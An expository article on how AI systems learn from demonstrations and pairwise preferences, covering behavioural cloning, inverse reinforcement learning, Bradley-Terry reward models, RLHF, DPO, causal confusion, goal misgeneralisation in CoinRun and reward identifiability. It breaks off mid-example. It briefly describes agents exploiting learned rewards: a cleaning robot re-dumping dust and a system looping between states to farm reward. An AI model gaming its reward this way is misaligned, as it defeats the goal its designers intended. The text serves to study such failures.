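# What demonstrations and pairwise preferences teach an AI system

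## How systems learn from demonstrations and comparisons

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods for teaching an AI system a task whose goal nobody has written down as a formula. The feedback is mostly of two kinds. In a demonstration, a person performs the task and the system learns from the recording. In a comparison, also called a pairwise preference, a person looks at two attempts and says which is better. Demonstrations are the older method. In the 1980s, the driving system ALVINN learned to steer by imitating human drivers. Developers of chat assistants use both, typically demonstrations first and then comparisons.

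People use demonstrations and comparisons because it is easy to make mistakes when writing a goal down by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The robot has only its sensor readings to go by, and it is not clear how to define "a well-scrambled egg" in terms of them. A rough approximation will often produce a robot that scores well but does the wrong thing. Human feedback removes the need for such a formula, but a system that learns from a limited set of examples can pick up the wrong feature of the situation, perform perfectly while the situation stays the same, and fail when it changes.

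### A robot and two boxes

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm that has to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every scene in the training data contains a large red box and a small blue one, and the person who trains the arm always wants the large one. She does not care about colour, which just happens to match size in these scenes.

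In this scene, a state is the position of the arm and the position, size and colour of each box at one moment. An action is one command to the motors. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one whole attempt, from the first movement to the lifted box. A policy is the rule that determines the arm's action in each state. A reward function gives a score to states or actions, and the sum of the scores over a trajectory is its return (many authors give later scores slightly less weight, which makes no difference here). A feature is any property of a state or trajectory that a policy or a reward can depend on, such as the size or colour of the box in the gripper.

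Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a common way of tying the last two together, with the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

Here each $\phi_i$ is one of $k$ features, and each weight $w_i$ sets how much that feature counts. Two features are enough for the arm. One equals 1 at the moment the arm lifts the larger box, the other equals 1 at the moment it lifts a red box, and both equal 0 otherwise. A weight of 2 on size and 0 on colour expresses what the person wants. In many current systems, a neural network extracts its own features from camera images instead of using a list that someone wrote, and the designers may not know what those features are.

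### Copying the demonstrator

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning. The person guides the arm through the task a number of times, the engineers cut the recordings into pairs of a state and the action she took in it, and they fit a policy to the pairs as they would fit any other prediction model. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the objective as

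$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

This objective selects the policy that gives the highest average probability to the actions in the data $\mathcal{D}$, without using a reward.

According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the method assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally and that one can infer the right action for any state from the data. If she is clumsy, the arm will be clumsy in the same way. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes another assumption, which people rarely state. The demonstrator and the robot act on different representations of the scene, meaning the sets of features through which they see the task. Copying therefore works only if whatever guided her is present in the robot's input or easy to recover from it.

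Cloning also has a well-known technical weakness. The policy trains on states that the demonstrator reached, but when it runs, it meets the states that its own actions lead to. A small mistake puts the arm slightly outside anything in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and colleagues quantified this in 2011, in a theorem that Sun and van der Schaar restate. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the demonstrator's states, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps grows with $T^2\epsilon$. For 50 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 2.5 mistakes per attempt, ignoring a constant. If the engineers can run the policy and ask the expert what she would have done in the states it reaches, the guarantee improves to $T\epsilon$, or 0.05 mistakes.

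That remedy needs an available expert, and it deals only with drift that the policy itself causes. It can help when the arm drifts to an odd angle above the table, but not when the arm is placed in a room where the large box is blue.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought a higher return. The inverse problem, which Ng and Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is to find a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would have been the best thing to do. In practice, an algorithm may guess a reward function, compute the policy that does best under it, compare that policy with the demonstrations, adjust the guess and repeat. Engineers can then train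 a policy on the final reward function.

Inferring a reward takes extra work, but Arora and Doshi argue that a reward transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. If someone fits the arm with a weaker motor, the cloned commands will be wrong, but "lift the larger box" will still be the right goal, and the system can compute new commands for it. The best-known application in the survey is a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, then trained the helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. However, a wrongly inferred reward, such as one for lifting red boxes, would transfer to the arm's new motor equally well.

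Here too, the method needs a model of how the demonstrator behaves. The classical version assumes that she follows an optimal policy for some reward and that the learner knows how the environment works. Later work relaxed the assumption of optimality because people make mistakes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats a demonstration as a noisy choice among all possible trajectories, where a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its return. Under this model, the demonstrator usually does well, sometimes does badly, and rarely does very badly.

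Neither version identifies a unique reward function. Ng and Russell noticed that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. As a rule of thumb, they preferred the reward function that most sharply separates the demonstrated policy from its alternatives. Formal analysis is needed to determine how much of this ambiguity would remain with unlimited data.

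In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They showed that their algorithm's policy comes close to the expert's performance even though it may never recover her reward. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a policy that collects each feature as often as the expert does earns the same average return as she does, whatever the weights are. For example, suppose a person lifts the large red box in every training scene and a robot arm learns to do the same. The arm matches her on both size and colour, so it does as well as she does in those scenes, but the demonstrations don't show which of the two she cared about.

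### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and a very non-human shape, which few people could steer by hand. But a person who could not produce the desired behaviour may still recognise it. The method Christiano and colleagues use repeats three steps.

The policy makes some attempts at a task, and the system picks pairs of short clips from them to show a person. The person marks one clip as better, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair. In the experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the clips lasted one to two seconds.

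Second, the engineers fit a reward model, a network that scores states and actions so that the clips people prefer come out with the higher return. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

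where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the two returns. Only the difference between them matters. With no difference the formula gives 50%, with a difference of 1 it gives 73%, and with a difference of 2 it gives 88%. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting means choosing the network's parameters to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

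$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log\big(1 - P(A \succ B)\big) \big]$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $A$, 0 if she preferred $B$, and one half for a tie. Suppose the model gave one clip an 88% probability of being preferred. If she chose that clip, the penalty for the pair is 0.13, and if she chose the other, it is 2.13. Training adjusts the parameters to avoid confident errors because they carry large penalties.

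Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize its return from the reward model. The improved policy makes new attempts, which supply new pairs, and the loop repeats. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback on new pairs during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

The human effort was modest. Training on eight simulated robot tasks used 700 human comparisons per task, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to make each one. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, for which nobody had a ready-made reward function.

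The method assumes less about the person than cloning does. She need not be able to do the task, but her choices must follow from a score summed over the whole clip, with errors that become rare as the gap between the two clips' scores grows. Real raters also make mistakes on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the answer is random. Sun and van der Schaar report that a plain classifier, which learns to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, often does better than the Bradley-Terry formula when the labels are noisy. Bradley-Terry is still widely used, and *RENEW* (2026) applies it outside reward learning, to correct a system's internal model of how its environment behaves.

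### The same methods in language models

A language model fits this scheme with little adjustment. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), the policy is the model itself, and a trajectory is a whole response. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict responses that people have written, is behavioural cloning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, adds the comparison loop. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did both with its model GPT-3. A team of 40 contractors contributed demonstrations to a dataset covering about 13,000 prompts, and ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then optimised the language model against it. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter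 model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The last step normally includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for straying from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it has seen. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty makes a separate reward model unnecessary. For any reward, the best policy under the penalty has an exact formula, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the reward is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. Substituting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a cross-entropy loss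 that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward network or reinforcement learning. The model's probabilities still define an implicit reward, which is learned from the same comparisons.

### Size or colour

In every training pair, one clip shows the arm lifting the large red box, with a return of $w_{\text{size}} + w_{\text{red}}$, and the other shows it lifting the small blue box, with a return of 0. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore depends only on the sum of the two weights. Weights for size and colour of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all give the person's choice a probability of 88%. The loss is the same for all three, on the training pairs and on any test pairs from the same room.

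Now someone puts a large blue box next to a small red one. The difference in return becomes $w_{\text{size}} - w_{\text{red}}$, and under the three reward functions the person chooses the large box with probability 88%, 12% and 50%. Demonstrations would not have helped, because a cloned policy that reaches for the larger box issues the same commands in every recorded scene as one that reaches for the red box, and those commands are optimal whether the reward is for size or for redness. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, would call size a causal feature here and colour a nuisance variable, but only the person knows that distinction, and more scenes with large red boxes would not add it to the data. If the learner settles on one of the two, something other than her feedback has determined which.

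## Behaviour, reward and features: what each means and how to test for it

A robot arm that lifts the large red box in every training scene may have learned one or more of three things. It may have learned the behaviour, acting as the person wants in situations like those in its training data. It may have learned a reward that ranks trajectories as she would, including ones nobody has recorded. It may have learned the features behind her judgement, so that the reward rises with the box's size and stays the same when only the colour changes.

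Getting one of these right does not guarantee getting the others right. A cloned policy has no reward, and a reward can rank every training pair correctly while using the wrong features, as the reward for redness did. Similarly, if large boxes were always heavier than small ones, a reward for weight would rank them correctly. A reward can also use the right features and still produce the wrong ranking. Suppose the person also wants the arm to stay clear of a vase. A reward that depends on box size and distance from the vase uses exactly her two features, but if it gives distance too little importance, the arm will knock the vase over to reach a slightly larger box. Engineers who know which feature a reward uses can predict which changes will make it fail. A reward for weight would still work if the boxes were repainted, but it would fail if a large empty box stood next to a small full one.

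### Having a feature and using it

Saying that a network "has learned" a feature can mean either that it has the feature or that it uses it. A network has a feature if someone can read it out of the network's internal activations, and uses it if the network's output changes when the feature changes. A reward model for the arm might encode both the size and the colour of each box but compute its score from colour alone.

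Researchers usually test whether a model has a feature by training a probe, a small and often linear model that predicts the feature from the larger model's activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Amnesic Probing* that a probe's success can be weak evidence that the model uses the feature. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe on BERT's activations could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, and whether it ended one with 83%. Always guessing the more common answer would give about 59%.

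They then deleted the information by training a probe, removing the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeating this with new probes until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing. Deleting phrase boundaries did not harm BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to slightly above 94%. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe could read out with 89.5% accuracy, cut word prediction from 94% to 12%. This removed 585 directions, and removing the same number at random cut accuracy only to 56%, so the number of directions removed explains only some of the damage.

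Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that deletion caused. Six is a small number for a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a network can have a feature without using it. These activations came from the end of the network, though, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduced the overall pattern, though not the exact numbers, and tried two deletion methods meant to remove less unrelated information.

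### Comparing the person's features with the robot's

Bobu and colleagues propose a formula for how well a robot's representation matches a person's. The person sees a scene through her eyes and the robot through its cameras and joint sensors, so they receive different observations, $\mathbf{o}_H$ and $\mathbf{o}_R$, of the same sequence of states $\mathbf{s}$. She judges through a representation $\phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H)$, which keeps what matters for the task. The robot learns through its own representation, $\phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R)$. The alignment between the two is

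$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \left\lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R) - \phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H)\right\rVert_2^2 \;-\; \lambda\,\dim(\Phi_R)$$

A higher score is better. The matrix $F$ linearly maps the robot's features to the person's. The squared term measures how far the mapped features are from hers, and the sum adds up these errors over all possible state sequences, using the best available $F$. The last term subtracts a penalty $\lambda$, which the designer chooses, for each dimension of the robot's representation.

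The formula is based on four desiderata. First, the representation should capture everything that matters to the person, so reconstruction error lowers the score. Second, it should leave out irrelevant aspects, which can lead to spurious correlations, so the formula includes a dimension penalty to discourage them. Third, it should take little human time to learn. Bobu and colleagues therefore restrict the translation to a linear one, since fitting an arbitrarily complicated one could require a great many labelled examples from the person. Fourth, people should be able to interpret it. The formula has no term for this, but a robot with a good translation can show people examples labelled with its estimate of their features.

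The two-box example is simple enough to compute the score by hand. Let the person's representation be 1 if the box in the gripper is large and 0 if it is small, and let colour be 1 for red and 0 for blue. The table gives the alignment of four possible robot representations, first over the two kinds of box in the training room, then over all four combinations of size and colour.

| Robot's representation | Large red and small blue only | All four combinations |
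|---|---|---|
| Size | $-\lambda$ | $-\lambda$ |
| Colour | $-\lambda$ | $-1.5-\lambda$ |
| Size and colour, as two numbers | $-2\lambda$ | $-2\lambda$ |
| Size plus colour, as one number | $-\lambda$ | $-0.5-\lambda$ |

Using a small number of dimensions does not rule out a spurious feature. Colour and size each take up one dimension, and a single number can mix the two. In a neural network the designer usually fixes the number of dimensions in advance, so the penalty is the same whatever the network learns. Only boxes that are missing from the training room can separate size from colour.

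The third row shows a different limitation, which is that the formula measures which features a representation contains but not which ones the reward uses. With a small $\lambda$, a representation that contains both features scores almost perfectly, yet a reward built on it can still put all its weight on colour. Bobu and Peng (2022) recognise this difficulty in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*. A robot that has to do many tasks needs a representation that includes some features irrelevant to any given task, and correlations among those features can mislead the robot when it learns a single task. They suggest selecting features separately for each task, possibly by asking the person.

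Linear reconstruction can also give misleading results. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that networks represent simple or early-learned features more strongly than complex or late-learned ones, even when they have learned both equally well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that common analyses, including regression, can then lead to strongly biased conclusions. Its extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation uses information that is hard to recognise in the numbers. Similarly, the formula may treat a feature as missing because $\phi_R$ encodes it nonlinearly, even if the layers above use it without trouble.

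### Does the person have one representation?

The formula treats $\phi_H$ as a fixed function that somebody could write down. When Bobu and colleagues computed alignment scores for earlier robot experiments, they assumed they knew the person's features. They offer no practical way to maximise the score when those features are unknown.

People's representations also change, although the notation treats them as fixed. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, point out that representations in the brain vary with attention, context, repetition and time, so researchers who compare them with a network's have to treat one snapshot, or an average, as definitive. The person who trains the arm may think only about size until she sees a torn box, and then start to consider the condition of the cardboard too. Bobu and colleagues extend their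 account to multiple tasks and people, for example by pooling everyone's features, but pooling brings back features that are irrelevant to a given person or task.

A robot has trouble detecting a changing representation. If the person rejects a large torn box and the robot has no feature for damage, it may attribute her choice to carelessness. Bobu and Peng call this feature confusion. The more flexible the representation, the more easily the robot can explain any one choice by features she did not have in mind, and only more varied input from her will eventually reveal the mistake.

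It is also unclear how much a match matters in itself. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that two systems can produce the same outputs from different representations, and different outputs from similar ones. They also cite Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who found that models with either very high or very low alignment to humans learned new tasks from few examples better than models in between. Still, a system's representation constrains what it will easily learn, so I would take a high value of $\psi$ to suggest only that the system may be easier to teach.

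### Four failures that look alike

Watching the arm pick up a small red box is not enough to tell what went wrong. Researchers have separate names for several possibilities.

| Name | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion | A policy or reward model relies on a spurious feature in place of the one that matters | The arm's reward model scores boxes by redness |
| Reward misidentification | A learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well, but optimising it produces bad behaviour | The redness reward passes every check in the training room, then trains an arm that lifts small red boxes elsewhere |
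| Reward misspecification | The designer specifies a reward that leaves out something she wants | A robot that earns reward for collecting dust dumps the dust and sweeps it up again |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The reward is correct, but in new conditions the policy competently pursues something else | A game-playing agent that earned its reward for a coin runs past the coin |

Reward misidentification is one possible result of causal confusion. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, use "reward confusion" for causal confusion that happens while a system learns a reward. The score on the training reward distinguishes the cases in the last two rows of the table. The dust robot scores highly, whereas the agent that runs past the coin scores badly.

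### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The coin example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. It used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent could not memorise a route, but in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

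Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level, generally without going for the coin. It missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely.

The reward was specified correctly. In the training levels, "get the coin", "run right" and "reach the wall" all earned the same reward, and the agent learned to pursue something other than the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning algorithms tend to settle on goals that are easier to learn, because they involve simpler features or give more frequent signals of progress. Frequency could matter in a second game, in which an agent earned a reward only for opening chests. Each chest took one key, and keys were scarce in the training mazes. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests,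 the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

The definition separates a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$: an agent pursuing some reward, which would produce it with probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, and an unoptimised rule, which would produce it with probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. If the true reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. Langosco and colleagues calculated both probabilities in a small grid world. A policy that always walked to the goal's old location counted as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun researchers have to judge from what the agent does.

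Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success without changing the training levels, using an agent that kept learning in the test levels but received no information about reward there. The agent could learn from those levels that the coin is not always at the end, but not whether the coin or the end of the level had earned the reward, so the algorithm itself must be biased towards the coin in some way. It is unclear how far that bias would carry over to other tasks.

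### What each test can show

The easiest test is to measure accuracy on held-out data, meaning pairs or actions kept out of training. This shows whether the system has learned the behaviour or the ranking in situations like those it trained on, so it cannot show whether the system relies on size or redness when the two go together, as they do in the training room. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the same problem in image recognition. Shape and texture go together in natural photographs, which can hide that people and networks rely on them to different degrees.

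The most direct way to test whether a system uses a feature is to change that feature and hold the rest fixed. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. They also tested the CoinRun agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, on 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference.

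This kind of test requires somebody to think of the right feature first. "Run right" and "reach the wall" predict the same behaviour even in levels with a randomly placed coin. Researchers could separate them only with a special level whose end wall the agent could walk through. The agent walked through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases, although its critic gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different wrong goals. Outside a simulator, it can also be hard to change only one feature, since a larger box is usually heavier too.

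Moving the system to a new setting changes many features at once, including some that nobody had thought of. This makes transfer a more realistic but less informative test. If the arm fails in a new kitchen, the cause may be the colour of the boxes, the lighting or the height of the table. Engineers then have to check whether the arm competently lifted the wrong box or fumbled.

Another way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and measure how well the policy achieves the true goal. Chen and colleagues built a set of grid-world tasks for this purpose. In one, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water. A policy can then get that reward by stopping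 anywhere. The training and test environments are identical in this task, and the failure appears only because policy training searches for high-reward trajectories and finds ones that are missing from the recordings.

On a version of the task with lava, standard preference learning reached an average true return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. According to Chen and colleagues, performance depended mainly on how many of the runs produced a reward for the spurious feature. One good run would therefore be weak evidence that the method works. A run can also fail for other reasons, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm that gets stuck, so it helps to check whether the policy scores well on the learned reward.

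Researchers use probes and saliency maps to examine the inside of a network. A probe shows that a feature is present, within the limits that the BERT experiments exposed. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that a probe can beat chance even on meaningless labels. A saliency map marks the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive. In CoinRun, the critic's map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Someone who saw only the map might conclude that the coin mattered too, but comparing images with and without the coin did not support that. These tools help researchers choose which feature to change next, and changing it gives better evidence of whether the network uses it.

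### When the difference does not matter

Suppose a robot arm is meant to lift large boxes in a warehouse that stocks only large red boxes and small blue ones. If the arm has learned to reach for red, it will still lift the right box every time, so its owner only needs to test its accuracy on a fresh sample from that warehouse. Similarly, accuracy on a fresh sample is enough evidence for a reward model that only sorts existing recordings of the kind it trained on.

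Two conditions have to hold. The situations in use must match those in training, at least in how the relevant features occur together, and nothing may optimise the learned reward beyond the range of behaviour in the data. The glass of water example meets the first condition but not the second. An arm with a fixed, cloned policy can meet both, provided its errors do not lead it into unfamiliar states. The owner would need to retest the arm if the supplier changed the colour of the boxes.

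## What unlimited feedback can and cannot determine

A reward function is identifiable from some kind of feedback if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. If every scene contains a large red box and a small blue one, a reward for size is not identifiable, because a reward for redness would fit the data equally well however many scenes there were. Real data is always finite, but the unlimited case shows the most that any algorithm could learn.

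In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out this limit for the common kinds of feedback. They treat each kind as a function $f$ that turns a reward function $R$ into data $f(R)$, such as the probability, for every pair of trajectories, that a person prefers one to the other. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group, and the best a learner can do is find the group that contains the true reward function.

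That may be good enough. Engineers usually want the reward in order to compute something else, such as a policy, which one can write as a second function $g$. If $R^*$ is the true reward and $R'$ is the learned one, the ambiguity is harmless when

$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

Every member of the group gives the same result in use. For instance, doubling all rewards never changes which policy is best. It matters where engineers use the reward, because the ambiguity between size and redness is harmless in the training room but not in a room with a large blue box.

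### Changing a reward without changing the data

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes to a reward function that keep it in the group. They write the reward as $R(s,a,s')$, a function of the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$, and they discount later rewards by multiplying by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for each step of delay.

**Potential shaping** moves reward earlier or later along a trajectory. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state, with 0 for states where the task ends. The new reward is

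$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the state entered to each step's reward and subtracts the potential of the state left. Along a trajectory these terms cancel except at the two ends, so the return over $n$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_n$ changes by $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the trajectory runs until the task ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every trajectory from that starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

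**S′-redistribution** moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. If $\tau(s,a)$ gives the probabilities of the next state, the only requirement is that the average stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big]$$

Suppose a robot arm's grip on a box is equally likely to hold or slip. The average reward is 5 if a firm grip earns 10 and a slip earns 0, and it is also 5 if a firm grip earns −50 and a slip earns 60.

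**Masking** allows any change to the reward on some set of transitions $\mathcal{X}$ and none elsewhere, so $R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s')$ for every transition outside $\mathcal{X}$. The set may contain impossible transitions, which the environment never produces, or unreachable ones, which no trajectory from a starting state includes. Lifting a large blue box is unreachable in the training room, so the data does not determine its reward.

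### What each kind of feedback leaves open

The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues for a fixed environment and unlimited data.

| Feedback | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states she visits |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution, masking of unreachable transitions |
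| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, masking of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Masking of impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Masking of impossible transitions, multiplication by a positive number, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero |

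Optimal demonstrations leave the most open because they show which action is best but not by how much. In symbols, let $\tau(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Then $R_2$ explains the demonstrations as well as $R_1$ does if some function $\Psi$ on states satisfies

$$\Psi(s) \ge \sum_{s'} \tau(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big)$$

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$. Even this assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes each of several equally good actions. Otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would fit her behaviour too.

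A Boltzmann-rational person takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta A^*(s,a)}$, where $\beta$ measures how reliable she is. The optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$ is 0 for the best action and negative for the others, and its size is the expected return lost by choosing that action instead of the best one. How often she makes each mistake therefore reveals how much expected return it loses. It does not reveal when in the trajectory the loss occurs, or in which outcome of a risky action, so the reward function remains ambiguous up to shaping and redistribution.

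Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal differences between total returns, and potential shaping with equal starting potentials changes all of those totals by the same amount. A fragment can stop before the terms cancel. In the extreme case, a person compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If she prefers the step with probability $P$, the Bradley-Terry formula gives its reward directly:

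$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a preference of 73% means a reward of 1. Repeating this for every possible step recovers the whole reward function.

However, Skalse and colleagues point out that their result depends on flexible comparisons, such as comparing one step with nothing, which raters are never asked to make. If both clips in a pair always have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step leaves all the choices unchanged, but it can change the best policy. Suppose a robot should lose 1 point per step until it reaches a door. A learned reward that is 2 points higher at every step gives it 1 point per step, so the best policy is to never reach the door. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that preferences based on a clip's return may fail to identify a reward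 equivalent to the true one when trajectories can differ in length.

A perfectly reliable rater provides less information than one who makes mistakes. The reliable rater always chooses the better fragment, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 100, so her choices reveal only an order. Suppose she ranks three outcomes, and a robot must choose between the middle one and an equal chance of the best or the worst. If the outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0, the robot should take the middle one, because the gamble averages 5. If they are worth 10, 4 and 0, it should gamble. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which choice is better. A rater with Boltzmann noise would choose the middle outcome over the others at different rates in the two cases, and those rates would show whether the robot should gamble.

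This benefit depends on exactly how the rater's error rate changes with the gap in value between the two options. If a bored rater answers 10% of pairs wrongly regardless of the gap, her percentages contain no information about its size, but a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise will infer a size anyway.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the feedback was collected. Skalse and colleagues show that the feedback in every row of the table except the last always determines an optimal policy there. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that Boltzmann-rational demonstrations also determine the ranking of all other policies, but optimal demonstrations usually do not. The ranking matters in practice because reinforcement learning often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal.

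### A constructed example with three states

In this constructed example, the discount factor is 0.9. From the starting state $s_0$, a system can go to $s_1$ or $s_2$, and the next step from either one ends the task. After training, engineers deploy the system in an environment that also allows a step from $s_1$ back to $s_0$.

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ to $s_1$ | 0 | 9 |
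| $s_0$ to $s_2$ | 0 | 4.5 |
| $s_1$ to the end | 10 | 0 |
| $s_2$ to the end | 5 | 0 |
| $s_1$ back to $s_0$ (deployment only) | 0 | 0 |

In training, the true return is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for the path through $s_1$ and 4.5 for the path through $s_2$. The learned reward produces the same returns but gives the reward one step earlier. It is the true reward shaped by potentials of 10 at $s_1$, 5 at $s_2$ and 0 elsewhere. Comparisons of whole trajectories therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards, and an engineer who checked every trajectory in the training environment would find no error.

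In deployment, the system can walk from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and back forever. It collects 9 on every second step, for a learned return of

$$9 + 9(0.81) + 9(0.81)^2 + \dots = \frac{9}{1-0.81} \approx 47$$

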